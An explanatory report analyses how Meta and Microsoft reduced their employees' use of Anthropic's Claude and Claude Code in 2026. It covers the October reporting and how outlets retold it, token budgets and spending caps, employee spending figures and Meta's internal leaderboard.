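# Meta's and Microsoft's cuts to their employees' use of Claude in 2026

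## What was reported in October 2026, and how well is it supported?

Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. During 2026, two of Anthropic's largest corporate customers, Meta and Microsoft, steered their employees away from Claude and towards other tools, mainly ones they build themselves. The Information covered the two cases together on 5 October 2026 in *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*. According to the article, Microsoft executives had projected earlier in the year that the company would spend at least $1 billion on its staff's use of Anthropic's models, and had since cut the projection by more than a third. At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had fallen from about 60,000 to about 30,000.

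These are large reductions, but much of the use remains. Cutting $1 billion by a third leaves roughly $670 million. But the news came as Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market, and headlines about two famous customers leaving spread more widely than the figures did.

### Claude Code, tokens, and the difference between a model and a tool

Anthropic sells Claude by subscription and by the amount used. Programmers often use it through Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to read, write, run and test code over many steps with little supervision. For example, a developer might ask in ordinary language why a web page shows the wrong date to visitors in Australia. Claude Code sends the request to a Claude model, along with some information about the project. The model returns an instruction, perhaps to search the project for the code that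 handles time zones. Claude Code runs the search and sends back the result, and the model selects a file to open. They continue this way, editing and testing the code, until the tests pass or the developer steps in. One request can take dozens of these rounds.

AI companies measure and bill this traffic in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The count climbs quickly because the model keeps no memory between rounds, so the program has to send the whole exchange again each time. If a session opens with 10,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, the model receives 68,000 tokens in the thirtieth round and about 1.17 million over all thirty. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the effect on the bill. Two Claude Code users can therefore cost their employer very different sums. Meta's halving of its users doesn't directly measure how far its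 spending fell, because the bill may have barely changed if those who left were mostly light users.

The model and the tool are also separate products. The model produces the text and code, and the tool is the program around it that gathers files, runs commands and shows the results. One tool can often run several companies' models. GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own coding agent, takes typed commands in a text window and can run models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'*, described a similar design for the Copilot in Microsoft's office software, where a router sends each task from Excel, Word, PowerPoint or Outlook to a model from one of the same three companies.

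So an engineer who gives up Claude Code for Copilot CLI may still be using a Claude model. This was true from the start of Microsoft's cuts. When the company prepared in May to end most Claude Code licences in one division, The Decoder noted, drawing on a report by The Verge, that Anthropic's models would stay available through Copilot CLI. The Next Web's *Microsoft's quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI* questioned Microsoft's stated motives but accepted that engineers would keep access to Claude inside Copilot.

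According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, Microsoft's $1 billion covered Claude Code, the Claude models inside Copilot, and Claude Mythos, the model from which Anthropic derived its public Claude Fable 5. If that is right, an engineer who changed tools but kept choosing Claude still counted toward the total, so changing tools would not by itself reduce it by a third. Microsoft must have expected its staff to use Claude models less, or to use them more cheaply.

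Meta's figure counts only Claude Code users, so it alone cannot show how many people stopped using Claude models. Some probably did, because one of the two replacements, Muse Code, runs on Meta's own models, and an engineer who moves all their work there no longer uses Claude models.

### The headlines and the facts under them

TechRadar's headline, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, had the strongest wording, but the text under it describes a reduction, with spending controls, limits on tokens and half as many users. The Information's verb, "wean", suggests a gradual process that ends at zero, though the article's opening lines report only that the companies "are working to cut" their employees' use. Asianet Newsable's headline, *Meta And Microsoft Reportedly Trim Anthropic Reliance*, fits the figures better, although "trim" understates a halving of users. The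 Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. (Inc. Russia) stated explicitly that neither company was giving up Claude completely.

Other headlines stated the motive as fact. The Czech magazine Computertrends ran *V Microsoftu a Metě omezují používání Claudu, je pro ně příliš drahý* ("Microsoft and Meta are limiting the use of Claude; it is too expensive for them"). TechRadar had written only that cost could be one of the biggest factors, and that the reasons were not so clear.

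No outlet reported a company-wide ban at either company. According to The Free Press Journal, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had been directing staff to GitHub Copilot but that engineers could still choose other models. An internal Meta memo in June set out a plan to move staff from Claude to MetaCode, a coding tool Meta built for internal use only. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reported that other models would still be available and that Meta's own models could not yet compete with the best.

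Both companies imposed narrower restrictions, which may have led to some of the talk of stopping. In June, Microsoft limited its employees' use of one new model, Claude Fable 5, while its lawyers examined Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data. The review was still open when Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) relayed the news from The Verge. Meta set strict rules that month for its applied AI engineering division, which is building Meta's replacement for Claude Code. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta was asking even that division's staff to keep using the outside tools, but with more caution.

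The cuts also apply only to employees. Microsoft continued to resell Claude to its cloud customers and build it into products. Asianet Newsable reported that Microsoft was still spending heavily on Anthropic's models for the Copilot features it sells. The French site Developpez.com likewise reported, in *Meta et Microsoft limitent l'utilisation par leurs employés de l'IA « Claude » d'Anthropic*, that the changes mainly affect internal spending and how staff work, and that customers keep their access to Claude. When the licence cuts became known in May, Fortune (2026), citing The Verge, reported that they would not affect Microsoft's wider agreement with Anthropic, under which Microsoft is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic is to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

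### One article and its retellings

Nearly all the October coverage comes from one paywalled article in The Information, whose figures come from unnamed people. The outlets that retold it added little or no reporting of their own. At least seven articles in four languages give the fall from 60,000 to 30,000, but together they count as one piece of evidence. In the longest chain of attribution, *Meta і Microsoft скорочують використання Claude своїми працівниками*, on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, credits TechRadar, which credits The Information.

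Microsoft's spokesperson confirmed that the company was directing staff to its own tool, and said that they could still choose which model to use. The spokesperson did not confirm the $1 billion, the size of the cut, or the monthly limits on AI use that Asianet Newsable described in one division. Microsoft also had reason to say that staff could still choose, since it sells Claude to its own customers and does not want to be seen rejecting it. Staff may have less freedom to choose a model in practice when a manager has just lowered the budget that pays for it. The Free Press Journal, Asianet Newsable and TechRadar printed no comment from Meta, so Meta's user counts rest on The Information's sources alone.

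Those sources may well be right, since the figures are specific and of a kind that managers in charge of software budgets would see. But the Microsoft figure compares one forecast with a later one, and nobody has reported what Microsoft paid Anthropic in 2026. A forecast can shrink because people use less, because they switch to cheaper models, or because the first forecast was too high.

The figures have become even less clear as they have been retold. *Microsoft and Meta push employees towards in-house AI tools over Anthropic's Claude*, from the human-resources publication People Matters, gives another version, which the table lists alongside the others.

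| Outlet | Microsoft's projection | Later cut | Meta's 60,000 and 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Free Press Journal | $1 billion this year, internal use | A third | Employees using Claude Code |
| Asianet Newsable | At least $1 billion annually, internal use | More than a third | Internal users |
| People Matters | At least $1 billion this year on "Anthropic's technology" | More than a third | Employees using Claude Code |
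| Inc. Russia | At least $1 billion a year, internal use | More than a third | Employees using Claude Code |
| TechRadar | At least $1 billion this year, internal use | Not mentioned | "Seats" in the summary, workers using it in the text |
| Computertrends | Could still reach at least $1 billion this year | Not mentioned | Employees using Claude Code |

Three of the four outlets that mention the cut put it at "more than a third", while The Free Press Journal says "a third". The difference is minor, and The Free Press Journal, which also dropped the words "at least", probably rounded. Computertrends is more misleading because it leaves out the cut, so its readers would think that Microsoft was still heading for $1 billion and had only asked its staff to hold back.

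It matters more whether the $1 billion covers only Microsoft's internal use of Claude or also what it pays for the Claude models in its commercial products. People Matters dropped the word "internal", so its version could include both. The Free Press Journal lists "Claude models offered inside Microsoft's Copilot", which could mean Copilot as Microsoft's employees use it or as customers buy it. But its article introduces the whole sum as internal use, and Asianet Newsable explicitly separates the two kinds of spending, so the sum probably covers only internal use.

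The Meta count has a similar weakness. A seat is a licence that the company pays for whether or not anyone uses it, while a user has presumably opened the program, though no outlet specified how recently or how often. The commentator Alberto, in *The Actual Reason Why Meta Got Back in the AI Race*, wrote that up to 60,000 Meta employees "had access" to Claude Code in April, which is an even looser measure. If the starting figure counted access and the later one counted active users, part of the fall would come from the change in what was counted. Most retellings describe employees using the tool at both dates, which is probably what The Information meant.

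Some outlets added material with no clear connection to the October findings. People Matters presented Microsoft's plan to end Claude Code licences in its Experiences and Devices division by the end of June as part of the new report, and worded it as though this change from the spring were still to come. It also repeated an Axios story in which a consultant said an unnamed client had run up a Claude bill of about $500 million in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. Nothing ties the client to Meta or Microsoft.

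TechRadar mentioned that the US Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and quoted a warning from Anthropic's share prospectus about "material revenue losses". The warning concerns the designation, but TechRadar's next sentence is about Anthropic potentially losing billions in revenue from two of its biggest customers, so a reader could easily think the warning was about Meta and Microsoft. The figures for Microsoft do not support "billions". A third of its projected $1 billion is about $330 million, so most of such a loss would have to come from Meta, and nobody has reported how far Meta's spending on Claude fell. The drop could be large, because The Next Web reported in *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic's AI models* that Meta's executives discussed a projection in the spring that was ten times Microsoft's, though both figures were forecasts.

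Earlier reporting supports the October story, though it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. The Verge, a second newsroom, reported Microsoft's licence cuts in May and quoted an internal memo in which Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of the division, explained the move to Copilot CLI. The earlier reporting on Meta also draws on documents. Mann's article for The Information, *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, used internal guidelines on how engineers could use Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. The Decoder also credits The Information for the June memo on Meta's AI spending, so the public record of Meta's cuts depends on one newsroom far more than the record of Microsoft's does.

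## How did Microsoft reduce its employees' use of Claude?

In May 2026 Microsoft decided to end most Claude Code licences in one large division. By early August it had made an OpenAI model the default in its employees' version of GitHub Copilot, which had mostly used Claude until then. It had also announced token budgets, which limit how much AI use each division may charge to the company. Later coverage reported that Microsoft had also lowered the monthly cap on individual spending in its Cloud and AI division, though few people there seem to spend enough to reach it. The new default probably reduced Claude use more than the cap did, because it affected everyone who had never picked a model.

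### Six months with Claude Code

Microsoft was recommending Claude to its own developers well before it gave them Claude Code. In June 2025 Julia Liuson, the head of its developer division, wrote in an internal email that Claude Sonnet 4 was the recommended model for GitHub Copilot, based on the company's own benchmarks. Slashdot's *Microsoft Favors Anthropic Over OpenAI For Visual Studio Code* quotes the line from a report by The Verge. The same division was the first to try rival coding tools, according to PC Gamer, and Microsoft let staff test models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Copilot.

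In December 2025 Microsoft widened the experiment and gave thousands of employees, including designers and project managers, access to Claude Code. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reported that the company encouraged even employees with no programming experience to try it. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* reported that engineers were to use both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, compare them and send feedback. Many came to prefer Claude Code over Copilot CLI.

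The reversal became public on 14 May 2026, according to People Matters' *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licences after engineers use it too much*. Tom Warren of The Verge reported in his newsletter, Notepad, that the Experiences and Devices division would cancel most of its Claude Code licences and stop using the tool by the end of June. The division makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and the Surface computers. Its engineers had about six weeks to move to Copilot CLI.

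Rajesh Jha, who ran the division, explained the decision in an internal memo. He wrote that Microsoft had offered both tools to learn quickly and compare them in real engineering work, and that Claude Code had been "an important part of that learning". But Microsoft could shape Copilot CLI directly with GitHub, the code-hosting company it owns, to suit its own code, working methods and security requirements. In the passages that Windows Central quotes, Jha based his argument on this control over the product and didn't claim that Copilot CLI had done better in the comparison.

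Warren's sources also gave a financial reason. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, and cancelling the licences then would lower operating expenses at the start of the new year, though it would save almost nothing in the old one. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a company changing tools for other reasons might also choose to do so at the start of a new budget.

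The decision was narrower than some later coverage implied. Windows Central reported in May that the plan to cancel Claude Code licences concerned one division, and The Decoder reported that it covered only "most" licences there. In June, however, Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* stated that Microsoft would terminate all employees' Claude Code licences. Neither outlet gave the number of licences, so it is hard to say how much of Microsoft's Claude use the cancellation could have removed.

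The loss of Claude Code in June may have reduced engineers' use of Claude less than the headlines suggested, at least at first. Copilot can choose a model automatically for users who don't pick one. The Indian Express' *Why Microsoft is cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’ despite strong earnings* reported in August that Copilot had mostly chosen Anthropic's models in Microsoft's internal setup. An engineer who switched to Copilot in June and accepted its defaults would therefore probably have kept using Claude for several more weeks.

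### A new default model and a budget for every division

In the summer, Microsoft made GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released on 9 July, the default for internal use, though engineers could still select Claude. Jay Parikh, the executive vice-president in charge of Microsoft's CoreAI organisation, wrote in an email to employees that moving more work to OpenAI's models "helps us get greater value from our token investment". In July, Microsoft also replaced Claude with GPT-5.6 as the preferred model for paying customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*.

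404 Media made Parikh's email public in *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, and other outlets had reported on it by 5 August. Tokenmaxxing means using as many tokens as possible, sometimes to do well on an internal ranking of AI use. The habit was widespread at Microsoft. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, had covered the company under the heading "full-force tokenmaxxing". When an interviewer asked Satya Nadella, the chief executive, how much tokenmaxxing happened at Microsoft, he answered "a lot".

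Parikh told staff in an email that Microsoft would now manage its spending on tokens as strictly as it managed any other critical resource. He did not ask them to use AI less. He wrote that the company wanted "more impact per token" and still meant to become "AI-first". Employees who followed the email could use as many tokens as before if the work justified them and more of them came from OpenAI.

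Microsoft set out the budgets in its internal guidelines for GitHub Copilot, which it had updated in July. Every division would have a target for its token spending, and Microsoft might add further restrictions as it watched the results. Открытые системы's *Microsoft ограничивает использование ИИ-инструментов сотрудниками* (2026) ("Microsoft is limiting employees' use of AI tools"), from a Russian technology publisher, describes a stricter system in which each division receives a fixed pool of tokens, which Microsoft later raises or lowers according to the division's needs and finances.

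The difference matters because a division can exceed a target but can't keep spending once a pool is empty. The guidelines are the better evidence, since 404 Media quoted them directly, and they suggest that the budgets were fairly loose at first. Microsoft asked employees to review their own spending, and ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* noted that they had tools to track it. But the guidelines didn't specify the amount of any division's target. They gave only a typical range, with many engineers spending from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand dollars a month, so an engineer with a $1,500 bill could learn little more than that it was normal.

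Microsoft declined to tell ITPro whether 404 Media's report was accurate. August is still the best-documented stage of the cuts, because there are direct quotations from the email and the guidelines.

The passages of Parikh's email that became public praised OpenAI's models but did not tell anyone to avoid Claude. By October, Microsoft's leaders had told employees to scale back their use of Claude in particular, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of The Information's article. The summary also said that divisions were managing their token budgets on instructions from senior executives.

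### What employees spent, and whom the cap affects

Microsoft employees keep an unofficial spreadsheet in which they anonymously compare salaries, bonuses and stock awards. In 2026 it gained a column for the dollar value of the AI tools each person had used over the previous 28 days. Business Insider analysed the entries in August and found a median of about $300. The highest entry was $28,000.

Mint's *Forget salaries, Microsoft employees are revealing how much AI they use* reproduces the figures for the seven organisations with enough entries to compare.

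| Organisation | Entries | Median over 28 days | Highest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | 14 | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | 12 | $526 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft AI | 15 | $490 | $10,000 |
| Cloud + AI | 107 | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | 69 | $250 | $3,391 |
| Azure | 33 | $241 | $7,500 |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | 25 | $134 | $28,000 |

The $300 median comes from about 350 US employees who chose to fill in the column, or roughly one in 640 of the 223,000 people Microsoft employed at the end of June. These volunteers may be unusually interested in AI or unusually worried about their bill, and there is no way to correct for either. The figures also cover every AI tool an employee used, so the median for Claude alone cannot be higher than $300.

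Entries made in August would cover a period when GPT-5.6 Sol was already replacing Claude as the default, so the spreadsheet is a poor guide to what people spent in the spring, when Claude Code was most popular. Experiences and Devices, the division that was due to give up Claude Code in June, has the lowest maximum in the table, but its median isn't far below the company's, so its staff were evidently still using AI tools regularly. The table has no figures from before the change, so it can't show whether the cancelled licences explain the division's lack of very large bills.

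The largest entries attracted the most attention. At least five people, one in each of five organisations, reported $10,000 or more for a single 28-day period. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* summarised these entries as some workers spending $10,000 to $28,000 every month, but the table doesn't show that this spending recurred. TechRadar acknowledged that the $28,000 could be a mistake. That figure came from Customer and Partner Solutions, which had the lowest median of the seven organisations.

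Business Insider found no meaningful link between how much AI employees used and their bonuses, pay rises or chances of promotion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026). If that holds beyond the 350, Microsoft's managers had not been rewarding tokenmaxxing with money, even if the company's internal culture encouraged it.

Microsoft lowered the monthly limit on individual spending in its Cloud and AI division from $100,000 to roughly $10,000 in most cases, Asianet Newsable reported. The median in the spreadsheet's Cloud + AI row, which presumably refers to the same division, was $325, so a typical user there could spend thirty times as much and still stay under the new limit. The old limit was more than six times the division's highest entry, so it can't have restrained anyone in the sample.

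At least one of the 107 people in that row would have exceeded the new $10,000 cap, since the highest entry was $15,000. One person at $15,000 costs as much as 46 at the median, and holding that person to $10,000 would save as much as taking AI away from 15 typical colleagues. But the cap alone would cut the division's spending by a third only if amounts above $10,000 per person made up a third of the total. That seems unlikely, because Microsoft's guidelines put many engineers between hundreds of dollars and a few thousand.

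The cap looks like protection against accidents and extreme cases, such as a coding agent that someone leaves running for days. It applies to AI use in general, not just Claude. An engineer close to the limit could stay below it by moving some work from Claude to a cheaper model, which is what the company wanted.

To enforce individual limits, Microsoft has to measure each employee's use, and a spokesperson told Business Insider that the tracking tool behind the spreadsheet figures was still in early testing. TNW pointed out that in Germany a works council, the elected body that represents a company's staff, has a legal say over any system that can monitor employees, even one not meant for monitoring. Microsoft would need an agreement there before it could use the tool.

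### What the $1 billion covers

The Free Press Journal didn't break down the $1 billion projection into its three parts (Claude Code, the Claude models inside Copilot, and Claude Mythos), so it isn't possible to tell from the total which measure saved the most. The licence cancellations reduced spending on Claude Code, but some of that spending would have moved to the Claude models inside Copilot as engineers changed tools. The new default reduced spending on Claude inside Copilot. Division budgets and individual caps could reduce all three parts.

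Changing the default model probably mattered so much because, until then, engineers who lost Claude Code moved to a tool that also relied mostly on Claude. This assumes engineers kept the new default, but those who had strongly preferred Claude Code may well have switched back to a Claude model.

The Information's projected figure of $1 billion a year is consistent with the spreadsheet, though the spreadsheet doesn't confirm it. Across 223,000 employees, $1 billion a year is an average of about $374 per person per month, and the reduced figure of roughly $670 million is about $250. A few very heavy users can pull an average far above the median, so an average of $374 for Claude alone is compatible with a median of $300 for all AI tools.

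The size of the reduction depends on which year the executives meant. The Free Press Journal describes the $1 billion as spending "this year", while Asianet Newsable calls it a run rate, a yearly figure based on the current pace of spending. If it was a run rate, Microsoft's monthly spending on Claude fell by a little more than a third.

If the reduced total of $670 million was for calendar 2026, monthly spending must have fallen by more than a third, because much of the year had passed before the cuts began. If Microsoft had been spending evenly, it would have paid Anthropic about $500 million by the end of June, leaving $170 million for the second half. That is about $28 million a month instead of $83 million, a drop of two-thirds. Spending was probably rising as Claude Code spread, which makes the necessary drop smaller. If Microsoft spent $300 million in the first half and had planned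 to spend $700 million in the second, for example, the drop would be just under half. If the executives meant the financial year that began in July, the cuts had nearly the whole year to take effect, and a drop of about a third would have been enough.

The reduction covers only employees' use and doesn't show how much Microsoft saved overall. Work that moved from Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol still used tokens and computing capacity, so the cost of running OpenAI's models will have offset part of the $330 million or more that Microsoft no longer expected to spend on Anthropic's.

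## How did Meta reduce its employees' use of Claude?

In the first months of 2026, Meta encouraged its employees to use AI, and Claude Code became their most popular tool. In June the company began to control the cost. It built a system to track spending and steered staff towards its own coding tool, MetaCode. In August it added Muse Code. By October the number of Claude Code users had halved. Layoffs can explain at most 27% of that fall, so most of the people who stopped using Claude Code were still working at Meta.

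### How Claude Code spread

Meta encouraged its staff to use AI. In 2025 Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. In January the company changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more, as Munis reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (2026). Engineers began using Claude Code heavily at about the same time, according to The Next Web's summary of a New York Times investigation.

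By April employees were competing over how many tokens they used. One had built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics on the company's internal network. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. In 30 days the company used more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. The Decoder gives a later total of 73.7 trillion for "just over 30 days". The difference is about a week's use at the earlier rate of 2 trillion a day.

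Munis estimated that the top user's tokens cost more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens, the cheapest rate for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates for the whole company differ by a factor of four. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026) put the total at about $900 million at public prices, while IBTimes UK's headline was *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*. The table shows the average price each estimate implies for 60 trillion tokens, and what a year at the same rate would cost.

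| Basis | Average price per million tokens | Cost of 30 days | Cost of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK's headline | $3.68 | $221 million | $2.7 billion |
| Munis's price, applied to all staff | $5 | $300 million | $3.7 billion |
| Wallstreetcn's estimate | $15 | $900 million | $11 billion |

The lower figures are more likely. AI companies charge much more for the text a model writes than for the text it receives. Claude Opus 5, a later model, costs $25 per million tokens of output, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Meta κυκλοφορεί έναν AI agent για προγραμματισμό* ("Meta releases an AI agent for programming"). Most of a coding agent's tokens are input, and much of that input is repeated text, which providers often discount. An average of $15 per million tokens would make sense only if about half of Meta's tokens were output at a similar price. A customer as large as Meta may also pay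 less than the public price. The leaderboard may also have counted tokens from other companies' models, which would reduce Anthropic's share of these sums.

Two unnamed people told The New York Times that Meta had projected at one point in 2026 that it could spend as much as $10 billion a year on Anthropic's models. The Business Times' *Meta took aim at Anthropic*, a reprint of the article, says that both companies declined to comment. The much-quoted $10 billion was the upper end of a projection, not the amount Meta spent.

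How the executives calculated the $10 billion is unknown. To reach it, Meta would have had to pay Anthropic about $833 million a month, nearly four times the lowest estimate for the leaderboard's 30 days and slightly less than the highest. The executives may have assumed token prices as high as Wallstreetcn's, or they may have expected use to keep growing quickly. Growth would have been a natural assumption in April, when Meta was still rewarding it. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, and he had encouraged such spending with "no limit."

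### From leaderboards to spending controls

Claudeonomics went offline two days after The Information wrote about it on 6 April. A notice on the page explained that someone had shared its data outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. According to The Next Web's summary of the New York Times investigation, however, Meta itself removed the leaderboards after token costs climbed.

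Both accounts could be right. The New York Times wrote of several leaderboards, and Meta may have removed others later. Meta also had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers. But the notice is better evidence of why Claudeonomics closed, because it dates from the day of the closure and gives a specific reason. The closure is therefore weak evidence that Meta was already trying to save money in early April.

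Management's tone was changing, though. Bosworth wrote in a memo that "nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them" and that token use alone did not measure impact. 张's *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* ("Meta goes from pushing AI use to managing it, and Zuckerberg admits mistakes") dates this warning to April as well. The warning was consistent with his earlier praise for an engineer whose spending produced results, but he was now telling staff that a high leaderboard rank would no longer impress him.

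The clearest turning point was a memo about AI costs that Meta sent to about 6,000 employees on 9 June. In the memo, which The Information obtained, Meta described an "exponential increase" in AI use and said that internal use alone was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026. Until then, individual employees and teams could not see or control what they were spending.

Meta responded with a central dashboard called AI Gateway, which would show use and spending across the company in real time. Automatic alerts for unusual jumps in cost would follow. According to 张, Meta also wanted the data to forecast its spending, plan its computing capacity and negotiate with suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reported that the company would announce the controls to more of its staff in the following weeks.

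MetaCode, which Meta promoted in the same memo, had previously been called Devmate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s AI Costs Spike*. To improve it, Meta used its Applied AI Engineering division, which was set up in March and had about 6,500 engineers and product managers by June. Many had been building products until Meta transferred them with little warning. Now they wrote programming problems for MetaCode to attempt repeatedly, which produced data to train it. The Information reported that they worked under limits on Claude Code meant to keep its output out of Meta's training data.

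It is less clear when Meta began to limit spending rather than just track it. The memo scheduled the full system of budgets and allocations for 2027, so Meta seems to have planned to rely mostly on tracking, alerts and persuasion for the rest of 2026. But TechRadar wrote in October as though token limits were already in force, and *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives* (Bratton and Holmes) described Meta as already limiting what employees could spend on Anthropic and other providers.

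Meta may have introduced some limits ahead of the full system, or TechRadar may have mistaken an announced limit for one already in force. Neither article gives the size of Meta's limits, so they can't be compared with the $10,000 monthly cap in Microsoft's Cloud and AI division. If Meta's limits were that high, they would have affected only a few very heavy users.

Persuasion probably did more to reduce the number of users. The Free Press Journal attributes the fall mostly to Meta "nudging" staff towards Muse Code and MetaCode, a milder method than Microsoft's licence cancellations. This explanation also fits the available evidence on timing, because Meta could start recommending its own tools in June without waiting for the 2027 budgets.

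### Where the 30,000 users went

Some of the roughly 30,000 people who had stopped using Claude Code by early October had lost their jobs. In May Meta laid off about 8,000 people and moved about 7,000 others to new AI projects. Infobae's *Meta critica a Anthropic, pero llegó a prever un gasto* (2026), citing Reuters, says the layoffs were part of a reorganisation called Project OT, which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had begun planning in January. A second stage was scheduled for November, too late to affect the October count.

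The departure of the 8,000 explains at most 27% of the drop in Claude Code users, and probably nearer a fifth. The higher figure assumes that all of them used Claude Code. 鲍, in *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖* ("Meta and Microsoft try to reduce employees' dependence on Claude"), puts Meta's workforce at about 78,000 before the layoffs, so 60,000 users would have been 77% of it. If the people who left used Claude Code at that rate, about 6,200 of them were users, accounting for 21% of the drop. Using Munis's figure of 85,000 employees lowers this to 19%.

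These calculations assume that the count of 60,000 dates from before the layoffs. It probably does, because the commentator Alberto said that up to 60,000 people had access to Claude Code in April. If The Information's sources were giving the count for June instead, the layoffs would explain almost none of the fall.

About 43% of the roughly 70,000 people who remained were using Claude Code in October. Unless new hires or new users affect the count, at least 22,000 people therefore stopped using it while they still worked at Meta. The restrictions in Applied AI Engineering can't account for all of them. Even if all 6,500 people there had given up Claude Code, which Meta had not asked them to do, more than 15,000 others must also have stopped. This supports Asianet Newsable's summary of The Information's article, which gives the push towards Meta's own tools as a main cause and the layoffs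 as a partial one.

MetaCode had more than 30,000 users by October and Muse Code more than 6,000, according to People Matters. MetaCode's users were not necessarily the same 30,000 people who left Claude Code, because MetaCode existed before the cuts under its old name. Without a count from the spring, there is no way to tell how many of its users were new.

The three counts also overlap to an unknown extent. They add up to about 66,000, which could mean 66,000 people who each used one tool, or as few as 30,000 who used both Claude Code and MetaCode, some of whom also used Muse Code. An engineer might try MetaCode because a manager recommended it but still use Claude Code for the hardest work. That engineer would appear in both counts, and Meta's bill from Anthropic might hardly change.

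The Muse Code figure is more informative because the tool was new. Meta released it in August, when Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, said that some employees were already using it and that he expected internal use to grow considerably, Reporter.gr wrote. By early October, about 9% of the workforce, or 6,000 people, used it. But even if all 6,000 had given up Claude Code for it, they would account for only a fifth of the drop. Most of the others must have moved to MetaCode or another tool, or stopped using coding agents. Some had perhaps used Claude Code mainly to climb a leaderboard and had no reason to continue once the leaderboard was gone.

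Employees who move to MetaCode might still be able to use Claude models. People Matters describes Meta's coding tools as built around the company's own models, but Asianet Newsable and 鲍 say this only about Muse Code. In June, Meta had told staff that they would keep access to other companies' models. If MetaCode offers any of Anthropic's models, some of the Claude use that disappeared from Claude Code could have continued there.

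### What Meta was still spending

In late August two people told The New York Times that Meta had cut some of its spending on Anthropic but was still paying it hundreds of millions of dollars a month. The Next Web reported that by then employees were increasingly using Muse Code instead of Anthropic's tools, and that Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI product, had told some of them that such a change could lower Anthropic's revenue.

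"Hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion a year. That is far below the projection of $10 billion, but it may not be below what Meta was spending in the spring. The two lower estimates for Claudeonomics are $221 million and $300 million for 30 days. If they are about right, Meta's monthly bill in August may have been close to its bill in April, and the summer's savings would have brought spending down from a peak in May, June or July. No monthly figures have come out for those three months.

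The latest figure covers only Claude Code. According to 鲍's account of the October article, Meta had spent more than $105 million on it in the most recent 28 days, or about $112 million for a 30-day month. The Free Press Journal, Asianet Newsable, People Matters and TechRadar omit this figure from their summaries, so it has weaker support than the user counts. It is still specific enough to consider, and it covers the same length of time as the spreadsheet in which Microsoft's employees compared their AI use.

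Two explanations could reconcile this with the August figure. Meta may have been spending at least as much on Anthropic's models outside Claude Code as on Claude Code itself, for instance to develop its own products. Or its spending may have fallen steeply in September, as more employees moved to Muse Code and MetaCode. Both may be true, but only a fall in September would mean that the cuts were speeding up.

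Meta's bill of $105 million for 28 days averages $3,500 for each of 30,000 users. The median in Microsoft's spreadsheet was about $300 for all AI tools. Because Meta's figure is an average rather than a median, the gap between typical users at the two companies is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. Still, a group that averages $3,500 must include many heavy users. That would be consistent with mostly light users leaving and the bill falling much less than the number of users.

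The spring estimates suggest the opposite. If all of Claudeonomics' tokens had gone through Claude Code at a total cost of $221 million, then 60,000 users would have averaged about $3,700 each, nearly the same as in October, and spending would have halved along with the number of users. If the total cost had been $300 million, spending would have fallen by more than 60%. This comparison is rough because the leaderboard covered AI use in general and its users were trying to run up their totals. Meta has not published a figure for Claude Code spending from April, which would settle the question.

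### The consumer agent

Four people told The New York Times that Meta had also used Claude to power and test an AI agent for the public, known inside the company as Hatch. Zuckerberg had described it as a personal agent that would work around the clock on its owner's goals, health, relationships and finances.

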